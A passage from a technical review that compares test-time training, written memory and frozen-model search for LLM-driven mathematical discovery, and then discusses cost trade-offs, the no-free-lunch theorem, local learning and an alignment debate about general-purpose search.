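2. For each program, the model reads summaries of the stored strategies and picks one that might help. It then writes a short instruction for applying that strategy to this particular program. If nothing in the memory fits, it proposes a new idea.
3. The model writes 64 new programs from each earlier one. Half follow the instruction and half don't, but the prompt always includes the guidelines.
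4. Every second round, the model rereads the results and updates both memories. It drops a guideline that no new result has supported for more than 20 rounds.

Liu and colleagues also added the same memory to ThetaEvolve. The table compares plain search with a frozen model, training, and memory. Lower is better for the Erdős problem and the first and third autocorrelation inequalities, and higher is better for the rest. The third inequality allows functions with negative values, and the determinant task is to find a 29 × 29 matrix of 1s and −1s with the largest possible determinant.

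| Search framework and model | Task | Frozen, no notes | Training | Frozen, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | Erdős | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| | First autocorrelation | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| | Second autocorrelation | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |
| TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B | Erdős | 0.380957 | 0.380932 | 0.380927 |
| | First autocorrelation | 1.505242 | 1.50525 | 1.504329 |
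| | Second autocorrelation | 0.944771 | 0.9472 | 0.949248 |
| ThetaEvolve, 8-billion-weight model | Second autocorrelation | 0.947375 | 0.9469 | 0.948148 |
| | Third autocorrelation | 1.519277 | 1.4930 | 1.464224 |
| | Determinant | 0.571085 | 0.5764 | 0.579938 |

Memory came out ahead in all nine comparisons. In the six that use TTT-Discover's search, it passed training's final score within the first 25 of 50 rounds. Training did better than plain frozen search in seven comparisons, matched it in one and did slightly worse in the other.

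The gap between memory and training supports only cautious conclusions. Liu and colleagues took the training scores from the original papers, not from new runs. Their own ThetaEvolve runs used one random seed, and they don't report how many seeds the TTT-Discover runs used. The time limits are also unclear. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report a limit of 10 minutes (600 seconds) for each mathematical program, while Liu and colleagues list 1,000 seconds for both the original system and their own. If the published training runs used the shorter limit, the programs in the memory runs had two-thirds more time.

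The frozen model's results give some idea of how much these numbers can vary. On the Erdős problem, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.380906 in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' best-of-25,600 test but only 0.380945 in Liu and colleagues' frozen search, which should have had the advantage because it could build on earlier programs. That difference is nearly three times the gap between memory and training.

The comparison between search with notes and search without them is more reliable, because Liu and colleagues ran both with the same settings. Their tests of the separate memories are harder to interpret. Either memory alone gave almost the full benefit of using both on the Erdős problem (0.380864 and 0.380865, against 0.380862 for both), but almost none of it on the first autocorrelation inequality. The two memories may interact differently on different problems, but single runs with an occasional lucky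 find would produce a similar pattern.

On two of the three tasks with Qwen3-8B, memory found better solutions than training even though both produced similar shares of valid programs, so the notes did not help mainly by preventing crashes. The search with notes also built more often on programs that combined ideas from separate lines of work. On the second autocorrelation inequality, such programs made up 24.7% of its starting points, compared with 18.6% with training.

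Qwen3-8B with both training and notes scored 0.944141 on the second autocorrelation inequality, slightly worse than with neither. The model being trained to write programs also wrote the notes, and training may have made it worse at writing them. Liu and colleagues did not test having a frozen copy of the model keep the notes instead.

### Equal attempts and unequal compute

With Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues found that memory used 82.8% to 84.6% fewer floating-point operations than training and took 47.7% to 58.4% less time. These savings already account for the extra model calls, beyond the 25,600 attempts, that choose strategies and update the notes. The comparison does not cover gpt-oss-120b, the model with the best scores.

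The time savings exclude the time spent running candidate programs, which is the same for both methods. On the Erdős problem, training took 11.67 hours and memory took 4.85, a saving of 58%. In a bad case, where each of the 50 rounds waits 1,000 seconds for its slowest program, running the programs adds almost 14 hours to both methods and reduces the saving to about 27%.

A fair comparison would give both methods the same compute. A trained run on the Erdős problem took 26.21 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP here is 10¹⁸ operations), and a memory run took 4.15. With the compute of one trained run, the frozen model with notes could make about six times as many attempts, or run six separate searches and keep the best result. None of these experiments gives it that much compute, so the usual comparisons at equal attempts understate what search and memory could do.

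However, the tasks may favour memory. All five are mathematical constructions, where useful advice, such as which optimisation method to switch to and when, is often easy to put into words. The experiments include no kernel tasks, on which TTT-Discover gained most over repeated sampling.

### Keeping only the best program

Beck and colleagues instead removed nearly every component. In each round of their method, Hill Sampling, the frozen model generates 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well.

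They compared this with an evolution strategy, which trains a model without gradients. It adds random noise to all of the model's weights and scores the altered model, then does the same with the noise subtracted. If the model scores 0.8 with the noise added and 0.6 with it subtracted, the method moves the weights slightly in the direction of the added noise. Each update combines 32 such pairs.

On circle packing with gpt-oss-20b, this training raised the average score but lowered the best one. Of the learning rates Beck and colleagues tried, zero gave the highest best score, and at that setting the system tried random changes to the weights but never kept any. Repeated sampling from the unaltered model reached a higher best score than any of these runs, and Hill Sampling reached a higher one still. On the Erdős problem, adding the evolution strategy to Hill Sampling made no clear difference.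 On the problem about sums and differences of sets, no method was significantly ahead.

Less varied output does not seem to explain why training raised the average score but lowered the maximum. Training did make the output less varied, but when Beck and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to restore the variety, the best scores did not improve.

They also tried keeping an archive of good programs, adding dissimilar ones for diversity, showing the model several programs at once, and giving it the code's output. On the Erdős problem, all of these did worse than keeping the single best program. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' results, although a list of old programs differs from a set of lessons drawn from them, and the models were different.

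These experiments provide little evidence about TTT-Discover's own training. An evolution strategy gets one comparison from each pair of altered models, and it must estimate how to change more than 20 billion weights from 32 comparisons. TTT-Discover calculates how each trained weight affected the probability of each attempt, which gives it far more information per update. Beck and colleagues tried weighting the best results more heavily, much as the entropic objective does, but only within the evolution strategy.

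The scale was also smaller. The models had 20 to 32 billion weights, compared with about 120 billion in gpt-oss-120b. Each run of the main Erdős comparison had 5,120 attempts, a fifth as many as TTT-Discover, and candidate programs first had to finish within five seconds. However, Beck and colleagues ran three seeds for each method in the main comparisons, and made the runs long enough for the average score under training to start levelling off.

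Hill Sampling does show that a very simple search with frozen weights can be strong. A longer run with a 24-billion-weight Mistral model reached 0.380898 on the Erdős problem, and gpt-oss-20b reached 0.380882. TTT-Discover's bound of 0.380876 is only slightly better, and it came from a model about six times as large as gpt-oss-20b.

### Training the model that writes the scaffold

*HARNESSTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a frozen model and a trained one, as PACEvolve++ does. The trained model, called the proposer, writes a harness for the frozen model, which then solves the problem. A harness, or scaffold, is everything around a model that determines how it works on a task, including its instructions, tools and rules for restarting when it gets stuck.

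In each round of the main experiments with a 9-billion-weight Qwen model, the proposer writes 32 harnesses. The frozen solver uses each harness for one session, in which it works on the best program so far and can call the evaluator up to 20 times. The proposer's reward depends on how much of the remaining distance to a published result the session's best score covers. For example, if the published packing has a total radius of 2.636 and the current best is 2.500, a session that reaches 2.568 covers half the distance and earns the proposer a reward of about 0.5.

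On circle packing, a larger proposer with 27 billion weights wrote a tool that takes the circles' centres, calculates radii that fit without overlaps, and reports any violations. The solver could then discard bad layouts without using an evaluation. Later the proposer added an instruction not to replace a working optimiser with a hand-written list of coordinates.

Ma and colleagues tested three uses for the feedback from these sessions, starting from the same 9-billion-weight model: training the solver, training the proposer, or freezing both and updating only the text that the proposer reads. Each version had 320 sessions, counting the proposer's own. After 128 sessions, training the proposer gave normalised scores of 1.00 on the Erdős problem and 0.90 on the second autocorrelation inequality. Updating only the text gave 0.34 and 0.41. Training the solver gave 0.26 on the autocorrelation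 inequality, and its score on the Erdős problem was too low to appear on the graph.

The trained proposer did this with half as many solver sessions as the trained solver, because it used the other half of its budget to write harnesses. The result is therefore evidence that weight updates can beat text at an equal budget, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found.

These results are tentative, partly because each comes from a single run. The version that trains the solver learned from 16 attempts per round, while TTT-Discover uses 512, so its failure shows mainly that this kind of training does badly on a very small budget. The version that updates only text is not Liu and colleagues' system, and a better memory might have done better.

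The advantage holds across a wider set of tasks. The trained proposer beat the text-only version on 11 of 13 problems, tied on one and was slightly behind on one. Some of the differences are large, as on the determinant problem, where the trained proposer scored 0.921 and the text-only version 0.517. But on the second autocorrelation inequality, the trained proposer scored 0.934, below the 0.945 that frozen Qwen3-8B reached in Liu and colleagues' plain search. Ma and colleagues attribute low scores on this problem to a much weaker starting program, and their results improved with a better one.

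Although a trained model produces the harness, other models can use it, as they could use written notes. This is a practical advantage over a LoRA add-on, which works only with the model it was trained on. Ma and colleagues gave the harnesses from the 9-billion-weight experiments to five other frozen models, and each model's average normalised score over 11 tasks rose, by between 1.2 and 13.4 points.

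### A frozen search with the same model

Ma and colleagues also collected published scores for SimpleTES, a search method that used the same gpt-oss-120b model as TTT-Discover but left its weights frozen. SimpleTES did better on six of the seven tasks for which they list both, and TTT-Discover did better on the first autocorrelation inequality. SimpleTES scored 567,503 in the fishing-net contest and 849.33 million in the scheduling contest, while TTT-Discover scored 567,062 and 848.41 million. When Ma and colleagues timed both TriMul kernels on one H100, SimpleTES's took 1,183 microseconds and TTT-Discover's took 1,291.

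The list of scores omits the number of attempts, so this is not an equal-budget comparison. But the scores show that gpt-oss-120b did not need weight updates to reach results of this quality, even on the kernel task, where the frozen model had looked weakest.

### Whether training extends what a model can reach

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning in general. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, by Yue and colleagues (2025), compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per question, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the models quicker to find answers they could already produce.

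The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a base model solves question A on 20% of attempts and question B on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.05%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to about 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model solves both questions almost every time, while the trained model solves A but has only a 12% chance of solving B.

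Some researchers responded by questioning the measure, since a model that makes hundreds of attempts at a question with a short numerical answer will sometimes get it right through faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that an attempt should count only if the reasoning is also correct, and reported that trained models kept their advantage under this stricter measure. Others questioned whether the models had been trained enough. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reported that much longer reinforcement learning on more varied tasks let a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts.

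Some of the confusion comes from the word "reach", which can mean possible in principle or affordable in practice. A language model sampled without restrictions gives every possible text some probability, so a frozen model can in principle produce any solution. But a program with a probability of one in a billion takes about a billion attempts to find. At two cents each, roughly the cost of an attempt in TTT-Discover, that is $20 million. A method that raises the probability to one in ten thousand lowers the sampling cost to about $200.

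The objective matters here too. When rewards are pass or fail, the average reward equals pass@1, and Beck and colleagues point out that maximising it can reduce the variety that a high pass@k requires. Some newer methods train directly for the best of k attempts. The TriMul experiments fit this explanation.

These results also suggest that the dispute only partly carries over to discovery problems. When every attempt started from the original code, training found almost nothing that repeated sampling had missed, roughly as Yue and colleagues would predict. The trained model did much better than the frozen one when attempts could start from earlier solutions. A long series of improvements requires many unlikely steps. If training raises the probability of a useful edit from 1% to 3%, a single edit becomes three times as likely, but five in a row become 243 times as likely. Reuse also helps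 a frozen model by letting it save each step before trying the next, and notes can raise the probability of each step without changing the weights.

The Erdős problem is the only one with results from all of these methods. The table gives the number of attempts for each method, and smaller bounds are better. The HARNESSTTT figures count calls to the evaluator but not partial evaluations.

| Method and solver | What changes during the search | Budget | Erdős bound |
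|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, gpt-oss-120b | Nothing | 25,600 attempts | 0.380906 |
| OpenEvolve, gpt-oss-120b | Database and prompts | 25,600 attempts, many cut short | 0.380965 |
| TTT-Discover's search without training, gpt-oss-120b | Buffer of programs | 25,600 attempts | 0.380945 |
| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | Buffer and the solver's weights | 25,600 attempts, plus training | 0.380876 |
| Test-Time Memory Evolution, gpt-oss-120b | Buffer and written notes | 25,600 attempts, plus calls for the notes | 0.380862 |
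| Hill Sampling, Mistral 24B | The best program | 35,840 attempts | 0.380898 |
| HARNESSTTT, Qwen 9B | The best program, its harness and the proposer's weights | Up to 12,800 evaluations, plus training | 0.380919 |
| HARNESSTTT, Qwen 27B | The best program, its harness and the proposer's weights | Up to 800 evaluations, plus training | 0.380902 |

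## Which objectives can be learned on the spot, and what it costs

Per-problem learning can work on an objective only if some of the system's early attempts earn a reward. The objective must also take little compute to evaluate, and there must be easier problems or intermediate scores that lead toward it. The starting model must already contain some useful knowledge.

Early rewards are necessary because of how the updates work. If a model solves a pass-or-fail problem on 1% of its attempts, about 47% of 64-attempt groups contain at least one success the model can learn from. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, a run of 25,600 attempts (TTT-Discover's budget) has a 97% chance of containing no success, in which case the rewards give the model nothing to learn from.

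If each of the 25,600 attempts took 20 minutes to score, as candidates can in PACEvolve++'s tasks, one machine would need almost a year. Paying for more machines would solve that, but it wouldn't help when the result itself takes a long time to arrive, because TTT-Discover's 50 rounds have to happen one after another. If the reward were the size of next year's harvest, a run would take 50 years. The usual solution is to use a simulation or some other quick substitute, and the system then learns whatever the substitute rewards.

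The starting model matters because it produces the first attempts. On ARC puzzles, the small model TRM never made up for a lack of pretraining, however long it trained on the test puzzle. LRTA* works with only a rough estimate of distance, but its maps are small enough for it to visit much of the area.

### When learning pays for itself

Learning is worth the trouble when

cost of learning + cost of search with the new heuristic < cost of search with the old heuristic.

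Suppose an attempt costs one cent, and a frozen model would need 100,000 attempts to solve a problem, or $1,000. If training costs $400 and the trained model needs 20,000 attempts, the total is $600, a saving of $400. But if the frozen model could solve an easier problem in 30,000 attempts, or $300, the same training would lose money however much it improved the model.

The compute needed for learning varies enormously. Fine-tuning on an ARC puzzle can take under a minute on a consumer graphics card, a TTT-Discover run costs about $500, including its attempts at the problem, and AlphaProof's test-time RL used at least 50 TPU-days per problem.

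A new heuristic can also make each step of the search slower. *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) discusses this problem for PRODIGY, a planner that learned rules for guiding its own search. The rules have to save more time in total than the planner spends checking whether they apply. For example, if a rule saves one second on 5% of decisions but takes 0.1 seconds to check on every decision, it saves an average of 0.05 seconds per decision, which is less than the time spent checking it. This condition leaves out the time spent learning the rules, which a planner can spread over many later problems. A system that learns for one problem and then discards the result has to recover all of that time on that problem.

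Nobody knows beforehand how long either search will take. A reasonable policy is to search with the frozen model first and start training only when the search has used as much compute as the training route probably would. If that estimate is right, the total is never more than twice the compute needed by the more efficient option. AlphaProof similarly tries its general prover on a theorem before starting test-time RL.

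### A ladder of variants

The case for learning is strongest when the old heuristic almost never works. If a frozen model solves an idealised pass-or-fail problem once in 10¹⁰ attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 25,600 attempts is about 1 in 390,000. It would need 10¹⁰ attempts on average to solve the problem, which would cost $200 million at two cents an attempt.

Now suppose there are five successive variants, the last of which is the problem itself. The model solves the first variant once in 100 attempts, and each time it masters a variant, it begins to solve the next at the same rate. It needs about 100 attempts for a first success on each variant, or about 500 in total, which cost $10.

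After its first successes on a variant, the model needs more practice before it can move on. But a budget of 25,600 attempts allows 5,120 for each variant, as many as TTT-Discover makes in ten rounds. Even if the model's success rate stayed at 1%, it would succeed about 51 times on each variant.

This calculation depends on the assumption that mastering one variant raises the success rate on the next from almost nothing to 1 in 100. If every rate were 1 in 10,000 instead, the first successes alone would take about 50,000 attempts. If mastering a variant didn't help with the next one, the model's success rate on the target would still be 1 in 10¹⁰ when it got there.

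The system also has to find a sequence of variants that leads to the solution. In the example, the five variants are given in the right order, whereas AlphaProof generates hundreds of thousands for each theorem before it is clear which ones will help. Making 100 attempts at each of 100,000 variants would take 10 million attempts. A shortage of useful variants may be one reason for AlphaProof's weak results in combinatorics.

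### An objective with no ladder

The assumption fails completely for guessing a random key. Suppose a lock has a random ten-digit code and opens only when all ten digits are right. There are 10¹⁰ possible codes, so a guess is as unlikely to succeed as an attempt at the idealised problem. A system could practise on locks with two digits, then four, then six, and become very good at trying codes in order without repeating any, but it would learn nothing about the code of the ten-digit lock.

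The problem becomes easy if the lock clicks whenever the next pair of digits is right, because the system can then work on one pair at a time. Each pair has 100 possible values, so five pairs take at most 500 guesses. The possible codes and the goal are the same as before, but the lock now gives partial credit. TTT-Discover gets similar partial credit from a graded score, which improves when a program is slightly faster than the last one.

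An objective can be simple to state and still impossible to learn on the spot. This limits any learning method, including one that changes its weights after every guess.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a general result of this kind. Let X be a finite set of candidates, Y a finite set of possible scores, and f an objective that gives each candidate a score. A search algorithm looks at the candidates it has tried so far, together with their scores, and picks an untried one. Let d be a sequence of m scores that it might observe. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any m and any d,

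Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over every possible function from X to Y. Averaged over all objectives, then, every algorithm is equally likely to see any given sequence of scores, and any measure of performance based on those scores has the same average. If hill climbing beats random search on some objectives, it has to do worse than random search on others, by the same total amount.

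The theorem still applies when a language model changes its weights during the search. It covers algorithms whose next choice depends on every earlier result, and Wolpert and Macready extend it to algorithms that choose at random. Retraining on past attempts is one way to use their results to produce the next attempt.

Later work established exactly when the result holds. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that a smaller class of equally likely objectives is enough if the class is closed under permutation. This means that if an objective is in the class, so is every version of it that assigns the same scores to the candidates in a different order.

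A simple example is a prize hidden in one of four boxes. The class has four objectives, one for each place the prize could be, and shuffling the boxes turns any of them into any other. Igel and Toussaint give the average number of tries as (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) for |X| candidates, n of them winning. Here the average is 2.5 tries, whatever order the searcher uses. For the ten-digit lock, the average is about 5 billion.

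If the prize is never in the fourth box, the class is no longer closed, and the order matters. A searcher who opens the boxes from first to fourth needs 2 tries on average, while one who starts with the fourth box needs 3.

Most objectives that people care about resemble the second case. A small edit to a program usually changes its running time only a little, so fast programs tend to have fast neighbours. Igel and Toussaint's *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* proves that the theorem does not apply to a class of objectives if neighbouring candidates' scores never differ by the largest possible amount, or if the objectives have fewer local optima than they could. Conversely, *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) shows that, for any combinatorial problem, no local search can beat blind search on the collection made up of that problem and every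 shuffled version of its scores. The theorem would apply to code only if the real pattern of running times were exactly as likely as one that assigned the same times to programs at random.

Igel and Toussaint also count how many classes are closed under permutation. With four candidates and two possible scores, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty classes are closed, and the share falls rapidly for larger problems. This argument is weaker than the one about neighbours, because nobody draws real problems from a list of all possible classes and, as they acknowledge, the closed classes could still be the important ones.

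Even when the theorem doesn't apply, a method can still do badly. Wolpert and Macready point out that a problem's structure helps only when somebody knows about it and builds it into the algorithm. In the box example, the structure makes a searcher who starts with the fourth box do worse than chance. In the systems this report covers, knowledge of structure comes mainly from pretraining. A model trained on human code has learned something about which edits make programs faster, and per-problem learning adds detail about one program.

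The theorem also assumes that a searcher learns about the objective only by trying candidates. AlphaProof can read the statement it has to prove and see what remains to be proved after each tactic. Wolpert and Macready exclude methods that use the scores of partial solutions. The random lock, too, may be easier to open for someone who can search the owner's desk for a note of the code. The theorem also counts only distinct attempts, so it can't show whether an update to the weights is worth the compute it uses.

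The theorem rules out a learning method that beats blind search on every objective. It leaves open whether one method could do well on all objectives with usable structure.

### Three planning heuristics, none of them best

The best heuristic can change even among simple, highly structured problems. *The Need for Different Domain-Independent Heuristics* (Stone, Veloso and Blythe, 1994) tested three general-purpose heuristics for PRODIGY on the same 150 problems in each of several artificial domains. Each problem had one to fifteen goals.

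The simplest heuristic, SAVTA, carries out an action in the planner's simulated world as soon as the action becomes possible. The other two wait until the planner has chosen actions for all its goals, then look for a good order. SABA-reactive considers only the actions that are possible at the moment, while SABA-memory also uses information gathered earlier about how actions interfere with each other.

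SAVTA, SABA-reactive and SABA-memory worked about equally well when the goals were independent. In another domain, the action for goal 7 destroyed something that the action for goal 4 needed. SAVTA would carry out the action for goal 7 too soon and have to backtrack, and this became exponentially worse as the number of goals grew. Both SABA heuristics found the right order without backtracking. In a domain with more complicated interactions between goals, SABA-reactive also failed, and only SABA-memory still worked.

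Stone and colleagues then built a domain in which a single action achieves every goal. SAVTA carries out that action immediately and finishes in constant time, while the SABA heuristics first plan for each goal separately and take longer as the number of goals grows.

This supports the claim that no one heuristic is always fastest, but SABA-memory's time grows only linearly with the number of goals in the domain where it loses, while SAVTA's grows exponentially where it fails. SABA-memory would therefore be a fairly good choice for anyone who had to use one heuristic in all these domains. Stone and colleagues recommend that a planner keep a library of heuristics and learn which one suits which domain. This takes much less work than making a new heuristic for every objective, and it is enough whenever a stored heuristic fits.

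### Why a general model can gain from specialising

Local learning is an early version of the idea that a model trained on millions of examples can gain from training again on a few of them. The system waits for a test case, finds the training examples most similar to it, and trains a model on those alone. Bottou and Vapnik developed the method for neural networks in *Local Learning Algorithms* (1992). In *Locally Regularized Learning Systems*, Bottou recalls that it reached an error rate of 3.3% on a character-recognition benchmark, better than any earlier system, but was "quite slow". Three months later, a different method reduced the error to 2.5%.

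*Local Algorithms for Pattern Recognition and Dependencies Estimation* (Vapnik and Bottou, 1993) presents a theory in which the goal of learning is low error near the test case, rather than the usual goal of low average error over all inputs.

Fitting a straight line to the curve y = x² shows why local training can help. The best line for x between 0 and 10 gives about 13.3 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. A line fitted only to points close to x = 3 is almost exactly right there. But at x = 9, where the true value is 81, this local line gives about 45, while the first line gives 73.3. A model that could draw parabolas would fit the whole curve and gain nothing from local training.

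Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, propose that large neural networks, like the straight line, have too few parameters to be accurate about everything at once, even on the kind of data they trained on. Temporarily giving up accuracy elsewhere can therefore improve the answer to one question.

In their mathematical model, the world contains d₁ concepts, and each input involves only s of them. The network has far fewer features, d₂, so the concepts must share them. The right output is a weighted sum of the concepts present. A single output layer can't give every concept its proper weight, because it has only d₂ numbers to adjust. In one case they construct, the layer's average squared error is 1 − d₂/d₁, while always answering 0 gives an error of 1. With 512 features and 4,096 concepts, the layer's error is 0.875.

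Near one test case, only a small number s of the d₁ total concepts matter. If k neighbouring examples share those s concepts, the squared error of a locally trained layer is at most of the order of σ² · s · log(d₁/s) / k, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the training labels. Because d₁ appears only inside the logarithm, doubling it from 4,096 to 8,192 with s = 16 raises the bound by only one eighth.

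The result depends on neighbouring examples having so few relevant concepts. Hübotter and colleagues checked this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using a second network to estimate which concepts were present. An image's 50 nearest neighbours together involved about 180 concepts, but a local classifier restricted to about 40 was just as accurate.

They also measured how much local training helped on ImageNet and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each test image, they retrained only the last layer of a network on the image's nearest neighbours in the original training set, so they used no new data. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

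| Data | General layer | Local layer, on its own test image | Local layer, on its training neighbours | Ten local layers, each on the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.57 | 99.01 | 100.00 | 36.38 |
| ImageNet | 78.33 | 79.39 | 95.19 | 77.04 |

Local training removed almost a third of the errors on MNIST but only about a twentieth of those on ImageNet. Language models also predicted text better after local training on 50 similar passages. On all three tasks, larger models gained less, as the theory predicts.

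This is a good explanation of why separate LoRA add-ons for each ARC puzzle can beat a shared one, but it is less clear how far it applies to TTT-Discover. Hübotter and colleagues trained on correct answers and left reinforcement learning on a system's own attempts to future work. In their image experiments, they also kept the network's features fixed and changed only how the last layer combined them. This kind of specialisation makes better use of what a model has already learned, which may not be enough for an open problem. Per-problem learning could remain useful as models grow, despite the shrinking gain, because people will also give larger models harder problems.

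### Keeping the new weights

Most per-problem systems can discard their new weights after each problem. If they kept the weights, the next problem might start from a better or worse model.

The last column of the table shows that the amount of forgetting varies a lot, even within one method. Away from their own neighbourhoods, the local layers lost about 62 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST but only about one on ImageNet. Part of the difference may come from how far training had moved the weights, since the MNIST layers fitted their neighbours perfectly and the ImageNet layers did not. These figures can't be applied directly to reinforcement learning with LoRA, which changes different parts of a model and uses different feedback.

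Retained weights can also be useful, at least on similar problems, as ThetaEvolve's transfer from circle packing suggests.

A system could avoid some of the conflict by storing a separate add-on for each problem, but it would then need a way to choose among them. In *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation*, Khan, Ramji and colleagues (2026) train a hypernetwork, a second network with about 300 million weights, to produce the add-on. It takes a question as input and outputs a LoRA update for the language model in a single pass. The language model then answers with its adapted weights. Adapting to a question involves no practice attempts or reward, so it takes very little compute once the hypernetwork is trained.

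They tested this on five language models with 1 to 4 billion weights, using seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and programming. The predicted updates gave average scores 0.9 to 3.8 percentage points higher than a single LoRA add-on trained on the same data. But fine-tuning all of the model's weights did better for three of the five. Another version, which mixes ready-made add-ons in proportions set by the hypernetwork, beat full fine-tuning on all five models, but it had more training.

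The hypernetwork can also generate several updates for the same question. The system answers once with each update and takes a majority vote. This worked about as well as sampling many answers from one set of weights, and often better.

Khan and colleagues then tested whether the updates could be reused. They averaged the updates for half of a benchmark's questions and applied the result, unchanged, to the other half. The shared update remained effective on these questions, which the hypernetwork had never processed. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep what a system learns, and it suggests that much of each update relates to the type of question rather than the particular question. They say that ordinary test-time training risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities, but their experiments don't measure how much forgetting their own updates cause.

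The savings depend on training the hypernetwork beforehand, which took about 1.3 million questions with known answers. The hypernetwork can predict a useful update when a new question resembles those. An open problem has no known answer to train on, and if its objective is unlike anything in the training data, a system still has to learn from its own attempts.

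## Is a system that learns while it searches still a fixed searcher?

Per-problem learning suggests a three-premise argument in reply to the worry that good heuristics work only for the objective they came from.

1. Efficient search needs heuristics suited to the objective.
2. One fixed procedure can acquire such heuristics from the objective and the environment.
3. It can do so for any objective at a tolerable cost.

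If all three premises are true, one fixed procedure can serve every objective efficiently, and changing the objective only means running it again. The first premise is only partly true, which helps the argument. The evidence supports the second for a useful range of problems. The third is false as stated.

### Heuristics that fit the environment

The first premise has good support. No single planning heuristic was fastest in all of PRODIGY's artificial domains, and on ARC, a separate add-on for each puzzle beat one shared by all the puzzles. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that discovery problems are especially hard for a frozen model because they require ideas beyond its training data. They add that learning has often overtaken search on hard problems, such as Go and protein folding. Go only partly supports this claim, because AlphaZero still needs tree search to play above top human level.

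Some alignment researchers think the premise overstates how closely a heuristic has to fit its objective. They think many heuristics fit the environment instead, and that a general method can produce them for a wide range of goals. Their main example is relaxation, which means dropping some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem, and using its solution as a guide to the original.

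Suppose a city has 100 streets running north–south and 100 running east–west, which makes 10,000 junctions, and roadworks have closed some of the blocks. If we relax the problem by ignoring the closures, the distance between two junctions is the number of blocks east or west plus the number north or south. This estimate is easy to calculate for any destination, and it is never too high, because closing a block can't make a route shorter. LRTA* could start from this estimate and correct it wherever the roadworks create a dead end, but each table of corrections applies to only one destination. A table has up to 10,000 entries, so covering every destination would take up to 100 million.

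Proponents give two reasons to expect many heuristics to work across an environment. One is that the same few constraints limit many goals. If a factory has one slow machine, its manager should plan around that machine whatever the factory is making. The other is that distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few summary quantities, such as prices, so knowing how to influence those quantities helps with many goals. The first reason seems to apply to code for graphics processors, where moving data to and from memory limits many kernels. A trick that reduces memory traffic in one kernel therefore has a good chance of helping another on the same chip.

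Proponents also expect ordinary training to produce general search inside large models. Solving a problem usually involves solving subproblems, each of which is a new goal. A search routine that accepts any goal can call itself on each one, and one such routine takes up less of a network than many specialised ones.

Critics doubt that search would account for most of such a system's performance. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations might compare ten plans, or even a million, but not 10¹⁰⁰, so the result depends mainly on which plans it generates. If the quality of plans follows a bell curve, the best of 10 random plans is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. A generator whose average plan is five standard deviations better would match the million-plan search on its first attempt. If someone replaced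 the goal in such a system, the generator would still produce plans for the old goal.

A related objection is that heuristics for algorithms such as A* are very specific to the setting and the goal, and that more powerful search would need even more specific ones. Proponents answer that relaxation can generate a new heuristic for each new goal. Critics also suspect that a network with only one final goal would accumulate shortcuts for that goal, but proponents reply that its subgoals would still vary. Proponents cite people as an example, since a new employee can organise a conference one week and negotiate a lease the next. Critics doubt that anyone could redirect an adult's whole mind by editing a goal in the brain.

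This dispute is about what networks contain after ordinary training, so results from per-problem learning don't settle it. But if some heuristics work for many goals, a fixed searcher has less to learn each time its objective changes, so a weaker first premise makes the conclusion easier to reach. Relaxation also supports the second premise, because it is a fixed procedure for making heuristics. However, it doesn't work on every problem. For example, ignoring eight digits of the random ten-digit lock leaves an easy two-digit problem, but the lock gives no feedback on whether those two digits are right.

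### What people still supply

The experiments come closest to testing the second premise. LRTA* uses the same update rule for every destination. TTT-Discover used almost the same settings for kernels, inequalities and gene data. On one inequality, its programs switched from gradient methods to linear programming without anyone intervening.

People still wrote the checkers for these procedures, gave AlphaProof's variant generator examples to imitate, and told the ARC solvers which symmetries to use. The value of such help varies a lot between problems. When Beck and colleagues removed the usual task description and starting code from Hill Sampling, its best score on circle packing didn't change, but its results on the Erdős problem got substantially worse.

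On Beck and colleagues' problem about sums and differences of sets, the starting program was misleading. It searched among whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse, with members that can run into the millions. Hill Sampling and all the methods they compared it with stopped at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. They then ran Hill Sampling without the starting code and added a note that the known solution has tens of thousands of elements, spread over a range of hundreds of thousands to millions. This run reached 99%, but it also used a different model and a longer time limit, so the note may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the earlier runs evidently did not overcome the bad start by themselves.

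The second premise is therefore more accurate if the procedure takes a checker, some starting material and a pretrained model as well as the objective. With those inputs, one procedure has learned useful heuristics for quite different objectives.

### The cost of switching goals

The third premise is too strong because it covers any objective, as the random lock and the no-free-lunch theorem show. Proponents of general search expect it only to handle a broad range of problems in a realistic environment.

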